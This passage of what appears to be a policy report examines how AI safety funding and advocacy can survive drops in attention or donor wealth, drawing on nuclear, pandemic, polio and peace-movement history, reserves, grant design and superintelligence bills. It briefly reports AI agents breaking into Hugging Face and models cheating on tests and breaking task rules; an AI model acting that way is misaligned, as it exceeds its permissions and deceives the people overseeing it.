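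The new fund doesn't replace MacArthur. Its entire starting budget was smaller than what MacArthur used to give in a single year, and Carnegie Corporation of New York and Longview were paying for nuclear work before they joined. Carnegie also announced $8.2 million in grants to 20 organisations in 2026, but eight of those grants came through the joint fund, so adding Carnegie's total to the fund's would count some money twice.

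The type of funding also matters. The 12 winners received money for particular projects. Toma argued that large, flexible grants lasting several years let an organisation hire good people and take risks in a way that small, restricted ones do not. Project grants could bring the field's total back to $47 million a year and still leave its experts without secure jobs.

### Pandemic preparedness after COVID-19

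COVID-19 killed millions of people and cost the world economy trillions of dollars, so it should have made pandemic preparedness easier to fund than almost any other kind of prevention. In 2021 an expert panel working for the G20, a group of large economies, asked governments for at least $15 billion a year in extra international funding. The World Bank and the World Health Organization (WHO) later estimated the funding gap at about $10.5 billion a year.

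Governments gave far less. The table shows three of the main requests.

| Request | Sought | Result |
|---|---|---|
| US pandemic preparedness plan, September 2021 | about $65 billion over seven to ten years | Congress never funded it as a whole |
| CEPI, which pays for vaccine development, March 2022 | $3.5 billion over five years | about $1.5 billion pledged at its fundraising summit |
| Pandemic Fund, which helps poorer countries prepare, 2024 | $2 billion over three years | just under $1 billion pledged by the end of October 2024 |

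The Pandemic Fund started in 2022 with about $2 billion in pledges. In its first round, countries asked for about $2.5 billion and the fund awarded $338 million. Like the nuclear consortium, it had many more applicants than it could pay for.

CEPI held its summit in March 2022, more than a year before the WHO declared the COVID emergency over, and still raised less than half of what it wanted, so people forgetting about COVID can't be the only reason for the shortfall. By then governments had spent enormous sums on the pandemic, Russia had just invaded Ukraine, and many voters were tired of the subject. The shortfall fits Healy and Malhotra's finding that voters reward relief but not preparation.

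The United States withdrew further in 2025, giving notice in January that it would leave the WHO and cancelling 22 mRNA vaccine development projects, worth nearly $500 million, in August. mRNA technology had produced some of the first COVID vaccines. Both decisions came more from the new administration's hostility to the WHO and to these vaccines than from fading memories of the pandemic, so a crisis can leave a cause with committed opponents as well as new supporters.

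Private funding has been steadier in at least one case, as it has in AI safety. Coefficient Giving funded pandemic work before COVID, and in 2026 it was trying to expand its biosecurity grants. But private donors can't replace governments in biosecurity, because stockpiles, disease monitoring and factories cost billions.

### Surviving with a small core

The sociologist Verta Taylor introduced the idea of abeyance in a 1989 article on the American women's movement. A movement in abeyance survives a hostile or indifferent period through a small, committed core of people and organisations. Historians had often treated the women's movement as dead between 1920, when women won the vote, and its revival in the 1960s. Taylor studied the National Woman's Party in the years after 1945 and found that a small group of women, many of them veterans of the campaign for the vote, had carried on.

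The party had few members and little influence, but it had strong leadership and intensely loyal activists whose friendships were built around the cause. It kept campaigning for an equal rights amendment to the constitution, and in the 1960s newer groups took over that goal along with some of the party's contacts. But this loyalty also made the party exclusive. A group of ageing friends who had campaigned together for decades was not very welcoming to younger women.

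Colwell and Bond name four organisations that had formed the core of the American peace movement since the First World War: the American Friends Service Committee, the Fellowship of Reconciliation, the War Resisters League, and the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom. Churches with pacifist traditions, such as the Quakers and Mennonites, kept supporting the movement when secular supporters left. Their members had a reason to oppose war that didn't depend on the news.

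The remaining peace groups were slow to oppose the deployment of American troops for the Gulf War in August 1990, and Colwell and Bond conclude that the movement was not ready to respond. More groups opposed the war when fighting began the following January, and about a third sent members to a national demonstration in Washington. The core had kept the movement going, but it needed months to mobilise and did not prevent the war.

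Concern about nuclear weapons has come and gone in the same way. The sociologist David Meyer describes how scientists began organising against the bomb after 1945, but within a few years people feared the Soviet Union more than nuclear war. Later campaigns revived the issue several times and helped to limit nuclear testing and some weapons. A few committed people stayed active between campaigns.

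A movement in abeyance keeps its goal but loses most of its organisation. The March of Dimes did almost the opposite, keeping its organisation and replacing its goal.

Nuclear research after MacArthur stopped funding it shows where abeyance may fail. A pacifist can oppose war for 20 years while working as a teacher, but someone who models missile defences or negotiates with Chinese officials usually needs a full-time job and access to colleagues. Technical AI safety research also needs salaries and expensive computing. MIRI survived its early years on very little money, but it was mainly doing mathematics and philosophy. Campaign groups such as PauseAI could probably survive on volunteers much longer than a laboratory could.

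Abeyance may also look more successful than it is, which weakens Taylor's idea as a guide to the future. Historians look for the surviving core of a movement that later revived, but they have less reason to study a small, loyal group that held on for decades and then disappeared.

### Whether paid staff help

In a 1988 article, the sociologist Suzanne Staggenborg compared formal and informal groups among 13 in the American abortion rights movement. The formal groups had written procedures, a clear division of work and usually paid staff. They lasted better through quiet periods because somebody's job was to raise money and keep the office open. Volunteers and informal groups were more likely to start movements and invent new tactics.

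Staggenborg found a similar trade-off in a further study, of two women's groups in Chicago. Colwell and Bond report that the group which built a stable, well-funded organisation survived and won some specific policy changes, but its goals became narrower. The informal group was more inventive and created its own alternative institution. A group that closes may therefore still have achieved something.

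The peace surveys support Staggenborg, though not conclusively. In 1988, 55% of the richer groups had a clearly defined structure with agreed rules, compared with 28% of the smaller ones, and far fewer of the richer groups had disappeared by 1992. But their money, larger memberships or better-known names could also explain why the richer groups lasted. Pam Solo, who worked for the nuclear freeze campaign, blamed some of its decline on leadership struggles and poor coordination. This suggests that a movement that grows very fast may not have time to build the structure it will need later.

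Paid staff can also wear down or replace volunteer activism in some ways and help it in others, according to Kleidman (1994), *Volunteer activism*, which compared three American peace campaigns between 1936 and 1986. Researchers had still not studied the link between paid staff and organizations' survival very systematically, according to Kim (2012), *Resource Mobilization and Organizational Mortality in the North Carolina Environmental Movement, 2003-2009*.

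An organisation's purpose may matter as much as its formality. *The pitfalls of winning* (2010) compares two women's suffrage organisations between 1910 and 1930, one of them the National Woman's Party. It found that single-issue organisations reacted more quickly to changes around them. A single focus would therefore help a group act when a policy window opens, but it could also leave the group with little to do after a victory.

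MacArthur's exit adds a condition to Staggenborg's finding. Paid staff keep an organisation going in quiet times only if someone keeps paying them. A think tank with ten employees and one large funder has a formal structure, but it can collapse faster than a volunteer group. Most professional AI safety organisations resemble the think tank, because a few donors provide much of the field's money.

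### When the danger really is smaller

The argument for continuing to give is fairly simple if public attention falls while the danger stays the same. Polio is a harder case because the danger did fall. Donors who stopped giving after 1955 were right that their money was no longer so badly needed for polio. Polio charities had also been receiving far more than their share of donations, given that other diseases were deadlier.

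The March of Dimes is good evidence for critics who say that organisations look for reasons to continue. O'Connor and his staff already had an organisation and searched for a problem to suit it. One of their 28 criteria was that the problem should threaten people of every region and class, which would suit the foundation's method of collecting many small gifts. They rejected geriatrics, though they knew it was a huge public health concern, partly because they expected it to bore the chapters. O'Connor said that closing such a capable organisation would be "a criminal disservice to the American people".

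A charity's staff are poor judges of whether it should close. They know the subject best, but they could lose their jobs, and most joined because they believed in the work. They hear most often from supporters who feel the same. Even sincere staff can find the evidence for continuing more convincing than an outsider would.

The foundation accomplished a good deal under its new mission. It helped build the Salk Institute, a major centre for biological research. It also reduced the shame that surrounded birth defects, and later campaigned for intensive care units for premature babies. It sensibly looked for problems that other agencies were neglecting. But these results don't show whether continuing was the best use of the money, because nobody knows whether donors would otherwise have given it to cancer research or spent it on themselves.

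Groups also have good reasons to keep working after a danger shrinks. The work may be unfinished, as it was in 1955, when most children had not had the polio vaccine and thousands of patients still needed care. The danger may also come back. Nuclear war seemed much less likely in 1992 than in 1982, but by 2022 a nuclear power was again making threats. A field that has lost its experts can't replace them within a few months when a crisis comes, because it takes years to learn how to verify a treaty or to earn the trust of foreign officials.

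Keeping experts through a quiet period is a kind of insurance. Suppose a small team costs $2 million a year and the danger has a 5% chance of returning each year. As a rough estimate, the team is worth keeping if having it ready would prevent more than $40 million of harm when the danger returns, since 5% of $40 million is $2 million.

The calculation is easy to abuse. When a threat could kill millions of people, supporters can value preventing it so highly that almost any team seems worth keeping forever. The relevant figure is the harm that this team would prevent and others would not, which is usually a tiny fraction of the total. A funder should also ask whether the team's knowledge will still be useful in ten years. Expertise in arms control becomes outdated slowly, but much of what people know about today's AI models may be obsolete within two or three years.

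A field can keep its expertise without keeping every organisation. Toma, who had closed an organisation herself, criticised funders who keep a favourite group on "philanthropic life-support", with enough money to survive but too little to do good work. She thought some nuclear groups should use MacArthur's exit to merge or close. When O'Connor gave up his foundation's arthritis programme in 1964, William Clark, the doctor who had led its medical work, became president of the reorganised Arthritis Foundation, so the programme's knowledge survived.

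On balance, support should fall when good evidence shows that the danger has fallen, but more slowly than the danger and not to zero. Cuts should fall mostly on work that others could restart quickly, such as publicity, and least on skills that take years to learn. This favours keeping a few well-funded teams over many weak ones.

For AI safety, the difficulty will be agreeing that the danger has fallen, because AI safety groups have an interest in denying it and AI companies have an interest in announcing it early. A group could reduce suspicion about its motives by stating, while its donors are still worried, which findings would lead it to shrink or close, and by letting outsiders judge whether those conditions had been met. O'Connor planned for the end of polio for years, but his surveys covered what else people would support and how loyal they were, not whether the foundation should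 continue.

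## How can funders protect research from a fall in attention or AI wealth?

The March of Dimes lost income because its donors no longer feared polio. If technology shares fell, an AI safety group could lose income even with its donors as worried as ever, because many of them hold much of their wealth in technology companies, including AI developers. Funders can soften such a loss by holding cash reserves, making longer grants, finding a wider range of donors and selling shares earlier. Each of these has drawbacks, and none would cover a slump lasting many years.

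### What the donors own

A long fall in technology shares would affect most of the field's philanthropic income. Coefficient Giving, the OpenAI Foundation and the Survival and Flourishing Fund account for about 70% of what the funders in Manifund's bulletin expected to give in 2026, and their funding depends on the value of technology companies. Moskovitz and Tuna made their fortune from Facebook and invested early in Anthropic. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large round of outside investment in 2021, and the OpenAI Foundation's wealth is its stake in OpenAI.

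In 2024, a writer on AI and effective altruism warned that a fall in AI share prices could cost AI safety groups both money and public support. The price of Nvidia options implied about a 15% chance that the company would lose more than half its value within a year. If that happened, other shares and cryptocurrencies would probably fall too, and some donors might lose half their capital. People who had warned about AI would look as if they had fallen for a bubble, and politicians would feel less urgency. He expected a milder funding shortage than the one that followed the collapse of FTX. He was not pessimistic about the industry, since about half of his own shareholdings were in AI companies.

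So far, wealth and attention have not fallen together. FTX collapsed just before ChatGPT drew public attention to AI. In 2025 attention fell, but giving rose. In autumn 2026 AI shares fell while AI danger was in the news. Bomey (2026) reported in *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* that Nvidia lost 47.5% of its value between 6 October and 20 November, while the technology-heavy Nasdaq index lost 17.9%. Investors were worried about tighter credit, the cost of data centres and a leadership crisis at Nvidia, none of which is much evidence about whether AI is dangerous. By 1 December Nvidia had recovered to about 34% below its October record, according to The Business Times' *Wall Street ends higher as bruised AI trade steadies* (2026).

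A real slowdown in AI progress would be more likely to reduce both attention and AI wealth, because the same news would disappoint investors and reassure the public. The slowdown would also give researchers more time, so part of the fall in giving might be justified.

The effect of a crash on grants also depends on how fast a donor is spending. A foundation with $10 billion that gives $500 million a year spends 5% of its wealth. If its wealth halves, it can maintain its grants by spending 10%. A foundation of the same size that gives $2 billion a year would run out of money two and a half years after the same fall. In remarks published by Stanford PACS, a university centre that studies philanthropy, Tuna said that she and Moskovitz were approaching "a spend-down rate", which would eventually use up their fortune. They have less room to keep grants steady than a foundation meant to last forever,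 though a crash wouldn't affect money they have already given. Coefficient also directed over $200 million from other donors in 2025, which helps only if those donors own different assets from Tuna and Moskovitz.

### Pledges and payments

Most of the large sums reported in 2026 were forecasts or pledges. In May, Nan Ransohoff, who works at the payments company Stripe, estimated that Anthropic's and OpenAI's stock market listings would create about $370 billion in new charitable assets. If donors spent a tenth of that each year, they would give $37 billion annually. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, was restating her model when he told Smith to expect "$40-ish billion" a year. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, called the figure a projection, not a commitment.

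The $40 billion would go to every kind of cause, including malaria and animal welfare. Berger noted that it is less than 10% of American giving. But even a twentieth of the $40 billion would give AI safety $2 billion a year, more than all the funders in Manifund's bulletin expected to give in 2026.

Anthropic listed on 19 November at $83 a share, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion. OpenAI had not listed by then, and Business Today's *Anthropic shares plunge after record IPO* describes a possible listing in 2027. The table shows what stage some of the money had reached. It draws on KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) and Manifund.

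| Source | Promise | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's seven founders | 80% of their equity, worth $112bn at the listing price | A pledge, with no published schedule in these reports |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 5% of Anthropic's shares, worth up to about $75bn | In October it still needed stockholders' approval and had no named overseer or recipients |
| Anthropic's employees | No total, but the company matches gifts of shares | Many can't sell or give most of their shares until spring 2027 |
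| OpenAI Foundation | $815m in seven commitments, for all its programmes | Nearly $200m paid by late September |

The founders pledged a share of their equity, so the pledge's value in dollars changes with the share price. Anthropic's shares fell below $83 in the week after the listing and reached $110.76 on 1 December. At that price, if the founders' holdings were unchanged, the pledge would be worth about $149 billion, $37 billion more than at the listing, though charities had received no additional money. If the price halved from $83, the pledge would be worth $56 billion.

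Selling shares also doesn't commit the founders to donating the money. According to Dir.bg's Bulgarian news report *Основателите на Anthropic продават дялове за милиарди, докато акциите поевтиняват*, Anthropic's founders planned to sell about $1.96 billion of stock within days of the listing, for unknown reasons. That is about 1.4% of their holdings, valued at the listing price. Agreements allow them to sell up to 29% after the company reports its first-quarter results.

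Past technology fortunes are a reason for caution about how much AI donors will give. In an Associated Press story on KSL, Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, said that few technology executives had "actually managed to empty the safe". He still expected AI donors to feel more urgency than earlier ones, because they see both great danger and great promise in the technology.

### Reserves

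A reserve is money that an organisation holds back, measured in months of its normal spending. Suppose an AI safety group spends $5 million a year and normally receives the same in gifts. If its donors halve their gifts for two years, it receives $5 million over that period and spends $10 million. It needs a reserve of $5 million, or 12 months of spending, to cover the difference.

If a fifth of the group's income is unaffected, it still gets that $1 million each year, plus $2 million from everyone else. It is then short by $2 million a year and needs $4 million, or 9.6 months of spending. The table shows how the result changes under some other assumptions.

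| What happens | Reserve needed | Months of normal spending |
|---|---|---|
| All gifts halve for two years | $5m | 12 |
| A fifth of income is unaffected | $4m | 9.6 |
| A fifth is unaffected and the group cuts spending by 10% | $3m | 7.2 |
| A fifth is unaffected but the slump lasts three years | $6m | 14.4 |
| All gifts halve for two years, and the reserve is in shares that also halve | $10m | 24 |

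The last row is an argument for keeping a reserve in cash or short-term government debt, even though shares usually earn more.

A reserve also lasts less time as a group grows. BlueDot, the training charity, grew from 6 to 20 people in six months of 2026 and plans to have around 50 a year later. If a group doubles its spending without adding to its savings, those savings will last only half as long. Groups that expand with money from a boom may therefore be in more danger than groups that stayed small.

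MIRI relied on a reserve from 2022 to 2024, when it spent about $13.4 million more than it received. But few groups will get a windfall like the cryptocurrency donations MIRI received in 2021.

Donors may reasonably prefer a group that needs the money now to one that is building reserves. Reserves also let a weak organisation carry on for a year or two after everyone outside it has lost confidence. If groups that together spend $1 billion a year all held 12 months of reserves, $1 billion would sit in the bank while researchers went without grants.

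A funder could instead hold one reserve for many groups. Sharing a reserve saves the most money when members need it at different times, as with fire insurance. An AI crash would hit most groups at once, so the shared reserve would have to be nearly as big as the separate reserves combined. Its main advantage is that the funder could spend it on the groups doing the best work, including ones too new to have savings.

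### Longer grants

In 2025, when attention was low, Coefficient gave BlueDot a three-year grant of $25.6 million, or about $8.5 million a year, in general support, which BlueDot can spend as it chooses. Jan Beckers's promise of €50 million for his foundation's GTR AI Safety Fund also covers several years, but it protects researchers less. The fund could spend it over three years, at nearly €17 million a year, or over seven, at about €7 million. No particular group can count on the money until the fund makes a grant. Beckers is also a technology investor, so a crash could make the promise harder to keep.

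A multi-year grant depends on the funder still having the money in later years. The FTX Future Fund promised grants that it then couldn't pay. Paying the full grant at the start removes that risk, but leaves the funder little power to stop if the work goes badly. Setting aside the full amount in cash and paying it out each year mostly avoids both problems.

A long grant gives little protection if it ends in the middle of a slump. A group can reduce that risk by having grants that expire in different years. Suppose the $5 million group has three equal three-year grants, one of which comes up for renewal each year, and funders halve any grant they renew during a two-year slump.

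| Income lost | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-year grants, halved for two years | $2.5m | $2.5m | $0 | $0 | $5m |
| Staggered grants, renewed at half size for three years | $0.83m | $1.67m | $1.67m | $0.83m | $5m |
| Staggered grants, renewed at half size for one year at a time | $0.83m | $1.67m | $0 | $0 | $2.5m |

If funders renew the grants for three years at the lower amount, the group loses the same total as it would with one-year grants, but it gets more warning, and its worst year is a third below normal instead of half. The total loss shrinks only if funders make short renewals during the slump and return to long ones afterwards.

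Long grants make funders less flexible. A funder who committed all their money in 2025 could not have paid for new work after the break-ins of summer 2026. Long grants make most sense for teams whose skills take years to build, and least for projects tied to a particular AI model.

### Donors with other kinds of wealth

Donors who own no AI shares should be steadier, but many kinds of assets fall together when investors are frightened. In the November sell-off, bitcoin fell to its lowest level in more than two years and gold to its lowest in more than a year, according to The National's *Anthropic's post-IPO slide shows hype not enough to ease AI investor fears* (2026). Both were also under other pressures, as bitcoin had been weak since a $6.3 billion breach of the exchange Binance in October, and gold investors expected higher interest rates.

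Nvidia fell 47.5%, but the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, fell only 11.6% over the same period and was still up about 8% for the year on 1 December. A donor with savings spread across the whole market could have kept giving much as before. Cryptocurrency fortunes, which have paid for a good deal of AI safety work, look like much poorer protection.

People who give from their wages are less exposed to share prices, at least until a crash turns into a recession. GivingTuesday donations rose by 9% in 2026, even though the event came less than two weeks after the worst day of the sell-off. But that figure covers only one day, and some of the money came from accounts that donors had filled earlier.

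Such donors are hard to find. Most of the people MIRI surveyed found it through a small circle of blogs, whose readers often work in technology. Persuading a property developer or a retired doctor would probably take much longer, and a group might spend years approaching people like them before it could replace a fifth of its income.

### Selling AI shares early

A donor can also sell AI shares while they are expensive. A foundation that kept its money in Nvidia from 6 October to 20 November would have needed to sell nearly twice as many shares by the end to pay for the same grant. But selling after a fall can also be a mistake. Someone who sold Anthropic at about $88 on 20 November missed a rise of about a quarter by 1 December.

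The main argument for keeping the shares is mission hedging, which means holding investments that gain value when the problem gets worse. If AI advances very fast, AI safety will need more money and AI shares will probably rise sharply. The 2024 writer estimated that a donor holding an ordinary index fund might give up 90% of the gains in that case. If AI stalls, the donor will be poorer, but the need will be less urgent.

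Mission hedging fails if the gains arrive too late. Critics pointed out that the period between soaring profits and disaster might last only months, too short to turn money into useful research. AI share prices can also crash while AI keeps improving, which leaves donors poorer when the work is just as urgent. One critic suggested investments that gain when AI shares fall instead, because extra research has time to work if AI progresses slowly.

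The disagreement matters less for money that a donor has already promised. Grants due in the next two or three years have a known cost, so a donor could sell enough shares to cover them and risk only the rest. The donor would give up any later gains on the shares sold. Many Anthropic employees can't make this choice yet because lock-up rules stop insiders from selling for a time after a listing.

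### Spending now or later

Money spent on research today can't disappear in a crash, and work on AI safety may lose its value if it comes too late. Suppose savings earn 4% a year after inflation, and each year there is a 10% chance that the critical period ends and later money becomes useless. Then $1 saved for a year is worth 0.9 × $1.04, or about $0.94, so on these invented numbers the donor should spend it now.

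A possible crash changes the answer. If other funders cut their grants, a saved dollar might rescue a good team that would otherwise break up. Suppose there is a 15% chance of a crash in the coming year and a dollar then does twice as much good:

0.9 × $1.04 × (0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × 2) ≈ $1.08

Saving now does more good than spending now, and this would hold as long as a dollar does at least about one and a half times as much good in a crash as it does today. But this applies only to the first savings, because once several funders have money ready, the best teams will be safe and the next dollar saved will do less. This supports a limited crash fund, held in cash, rather than saving most of the money.

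Funders also save unintentionally when their staff don't have time to give the money away. Coefficient has named staff time as the main limit on its growth, and unspent money can still lose value if the market falls.

### Is public money steadier?

Governments can borrow when markets fall, so their grants don't have to fall with share prices. Their record on asteroids is a fair test of whether they keep funding work to prevent a disaster that hardly anyone thinks about. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find, within 15 years, 90% of the nearby asteroids at least 140 metres wide, which are big enough to destroy a city.

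NASA's budget for this work rose from $4 million in 2009 to about $20 million by 2012, after President Obama proposed sending astronauts to an asteroid. In February 2013, a meteor exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured more than a thousand people. The budget reached $40 million in 2014. Part of the increase came before the meteor, and the programme kept growing after news coverage had faded. In 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and changed its orbit.

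Yet NASA missed the 2020 deadline, having found fewer than half of the asteroids. In the year of its successful crash, it proposed a deep cut in the next year's funding for a space telescope designed to find the rest, and delayed its launch by about two years, because other missions needed the money. Public funding for asteroid defence has lasted, but for long periods it has been too small for the job Congress set.

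AI safety would probably fare worse. No industry profits from asteroids, and astronomers can estimate how many they have yet to find. AI companies have reasons to oppose some of the work, and a new government can reverse its predecessor's policy, as happened with US funding for mRNA vaccines. Berger told Smith that government AI safety institutes had struggled to keep their staff. He sees a role for philanthropy in training experts whom regulators can hire later. A group that relies on public money risks losing it after an election instead of a market crash, so public money is more useful as an addition to private gifts than as a replacement.

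### Independence from AI companies

Money from AI shares also creates a conflict of interest. Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI is coming to depend on the value of the companies under scrutiny. Strict safety rules could lower the price of shares that donors plan to give away, so even donors who don't seek personal profit might prefer mild rules that leave more for charity. Some critics compare AI safety donors who own AI shares to climate donors who invest in oil.

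A financial conflict of interest doesn't always decide what donors fund. Tallinn's published priorities include speed limits on AI, liability laws and off-switches, any of which could hurt his investments. But outsiders can't see which grants a donor decided against.

Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting from it personally, a spokesperson told The New York Times, according to KSL. But the nonprofit will still have more to give if Anthropic does well.

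Coefficient's newer rule, announced in October 2026, goes further. By default, Coefficient and Good Ventures, the couple's foundation, will keep no stake in the for-profit AI and biosecurity companies they invest in. They give the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, which buys mosquito nets, so that Coefficient has no financial interest in companies that its policy grants might affect. The charity says Coefficient expects to make several hundred million dollars' worth of these investments by the end of 2027, but the future value of the shares is uncertain. Coefficient gives up any profits it could have put into more safety research, and the charity takes on some of the risk that AI share prices will fall.

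The Astralis Foundation accepts no money from major AI companies or their employees, or from governments or political parties active in AI policy. No single donor dominates its funding. In 2026 the policy gives up a lot of potential funding, because it excludes Anthropic's newly rich staff, who may be the largest group of potential donors who already understand the subject. It also may not fully protect Astralis from a crash in AI share prices, since a donor can own AI shares without working for an AI company.

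Independence matters most for groups that inspect AI companies or lobby for laws that bind them, because their conclusions are worth little if the public thinks the companies' shareholders paid for them. A mathematician working on how to make AI systems reliable has less reason to refuse shareholders' money. Funders like Astralis could do the most good by funding these groups first and leaving other research to donors with AI fortunes.

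## How do advocates keep public and political support between crises?

Advocates can do little to stop attention from fading, but they can use quiet periods to draft laws, win over politicians and train people, so that they are ready when attention returns. Some AI safety groups did this, and less than two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a British MP introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. The government refused to support it, so being prepared was not enough. Advocates disagree about how to use the quiet years. Of four strategies they have proposed, talking directly to politicians has the clearest results so far.

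### Policy windows

The political scientist John Kingdon described policy windows in 1984, in a study of the US federal government. Signé (2026) explains in *From agenda setting to policy adoption* that three things have to come together: politicians recognise a problem, a workable proposal exists, and political conditions favour action. These usually develop separately and coincide only briefly.

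Kingdon warned that once a window opens, "it is too late to develop a new proposal from scratch". Politicians can turn to a new problem quickly, but experts, officials and interest groups may need years or decades to revise a proposal and get used to it. An AI law written in the week after a disaster would not have gone through that process.

Cairney (2018), in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, draws some practical lessons from later research:

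- Elections may be the most frequent source of windows, according to a study of Canadian politics, so advocates can plan for some of them.
- Advocates can save time by importing a proposal that another country has already debated.
- One determined person can achieve more in a city or a small country than in Washington.
- Politicians often choose a vague solution while a window is open, and it may come to nothing unless someone has worked out the details.

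Research by Thomas Birkland, cited by Signé, found that a disaster's chance of opening a policy window depends partly on whether its causes are clear and whether organised groups are ready to act. Windows close when a crisis passes, a key official leaves or no single proposal wins out, according to a summary of Kingdon's work in the Commons Library, a collection of resources for campaigners.

Public attention also influences politicians on some subjects more than others. Signé describes a 2024 study in which social media discussion of AI led to more attention in Congress when it was about the economy, but not when it was about ethics. A campaign about jobs may therefore get Congress's attention more easily than one about AI escaping human control, though the study didn't test that comparison.

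Kingdon's theory, like Downs's issue-attention cycle, can be made to fit almost any case in hindsight, so it is more useful to advocates as a checklist than as a forecast.

### Two bills to ban superintelligence

ControlAI had a proposal ready before the autumn of 2026. Its founder, Miotti, wrote in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that the group had spent months sharing a draft bill with congressional offices of both parties. ControlAI also drafted the British bill, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), and advised on the American one, according to the Turkish news site Mynet's *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! “Çernobil boyutunda felaket” uyarısı geldi*. The details of the American bill below come from The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

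| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced | 8 September 2026, by the Labour MP Alex Sobel | 23 September by Senator Bernie Sanders, 24 September by Representative Greg Casar |
| Superintelligence | Banned | Banned |
| Other advanced AI | Government monitors and restricts "precursors" to superintelligence | No training above 10²⁵ calculations until a new department is staffed and has safety rules |
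| Other countries | Government seeks an international ban | Government seeks international agreements |
| Progress by early November | Second reading due on 13 November, without government support | In committee in both chambers |

More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back the British bill (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). But Sobel had introduced it through a procedure that lets an ordinary MP make a short case for a new law, and such bills seldom pass without the government's help. In Kingdon's terms, the problem and the proposal were in place, but the political conditions were missing.

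The American bill had equally poor prospects while Republicans controlled Congress. Then the Democrats won both chambers on 3 November, and Representative Yassamin Ansari called the next day for a pause and a ban to top the party's agenda, according to the Hong Kong site HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*. A new Congress is an opening that advocates can anticipate. But the bill will expire with the old Congress in January, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it, and President Trump could veto it. In September he told the United Nations that his government would encourage superintelligence and "not rein it in", as Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reported.

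The American bill also shows why trained people matter. Its pause would last until the new department was fully staffed, so if too few people knew how to do the work, the government would have to extend the pause or hire unqualified people.

Importing a proposal from another country saves time but makes it easier for opponents to attack. *Dirty Little Secret Comes Out About Bernie Sander's 'Doomer' Push* (2026), a hostile article on the conservative American site RedState, used ControlAI's role in both the American bill and its foreign counterpart to present the American bill as a foreign socialist idea. It also pointed out that Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, supports ControlAI.

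Advocates don't all want the same law, and their disagreement could help close the window for passing one. Miotti rejects the slower pace that heads of AI companies called for in September because he thinks it would only delay extinction. In July, members of both American parties sponsored a narrower bill that would require companies to stay able to shut down their systems. A narrow bill might attract more votes, but supporters of a ban could see it as an excuse for doing nothing more.

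### Serving aims that governments already have

In the Transformer article *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Jess Whittlestone, who advises a British think tank on AI policy, recommends policies that reduce AI risks and also serve a government's existing aims. For example, governments could support protective technology, such as AI that speeds up vaccine development. They could pay experts to track what AI systems can do, which also helps with national security and economic planning. They could also prepare for emergencies such as AI-assisted attacks on power grids.

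Presenting AI safety work as security work can help it continue while politicians have no interest in safety. Britain's government, for example, renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, when interest was low. The institute went on to study dangerous behaviour in AI models, such as cheating on tests and breaking the rules of a task, though the new name may not be why it survived.

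A proposal that fits a government's stated aims may still not be carried out. Companies that make DNA to order could check whether a customer is trying to obtain a dangerous virus. The Trump administration's AI plan mentioned such checks, but they were still not compulsory in mid-2026, according to *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a post by the head of CeSIA, a French AI safety think tank.

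The main objection is that politicians who adopt a policy without understanding the danger will drop it when it becomes inconvenient. The CeSIA post describes a joint submission by about ten organisations, most of which had signed a call for limits on dangerous AI. The final text named no specific risks, to avoid putting officials off. CeSIA refused to sign it and sent its own submission.

Whittlestone insists that the benefits to the government be real and that advocates not hide their purpose. She also wants other groups to keep arguing openly for AI safety and to draft rules for when politicians are more interested. Her approach can therefore help advocates make progress during a quiet period, but it doesn't replace persuasion.

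### Telling many politicians, many times

The head of CeSIA argues that AI safety already has enough policy ideas, but too few powerful people have heard why those policies are needed. He estimates that most of the 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk from AI. Companies get far more of their time. In 2023, 84 of 97 senior European Commission meetings on AI were with industry and 12 were with civil society.

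One meeting will rarely change a politician's mind, so he wants several groups to deliver the same message independently. He says funders should stop treating this as duplication and judge the work by how many minds it changes. In support, he cites research in which ten-minute doorstep conversations shifted voters' attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations, which would move someone from the 50th percentile only to about the 53rd. Officials who have never thought about AI risk might move further than voters who already have firm opinions, but nobody seems to have measured this.

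Persuading legislators directly has had the most visible results. In Canada, one ControlAI employee persuaded MPs from several parties to sign a statement, and parliamentary hearings on superintelligence followed. ControlAI's small British team had similar success. In the United States, about 40 members of Congress had publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control by mid-2026, up from a handful in early 2023.

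The American number grew from about four members to 40 between early 2023 and mid-2026, which means one doubling a year. The CeSIA post says it has been doubling roughly every 5.5 months, but at that rate over the whole period, even a single member would have become more than 150. Many of these members may have been reacting to new AI systems rather than to advocates. Talking about a danger is also easy, and the post counts only about three members who push for safety even when it hurts them.

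According to the post, critics such as the policy writer Dean Ball worry that persuading politicians too early will produce bad laws that are hard to repeal. The post replies that bad laws matter less if the chance of an AI takeover is close to 50%, but that won't convince anyone who thinks the chance is much smaller. Another objection is that a think tank known for campaigning may lose its invitations to technical and diplomatic meetings. The post suggests having some groups campaign while others advise, as in older policy fields.

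Even a group that believes in preparation can miss its chance. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model drew officials' attention to AI hacking. CeSIA tried to use the opportunity, but its head admits it made mistakes and was too slow. The officials he met became more interested in hacking, but not in the risk of losing control of AI.

### Building a membership

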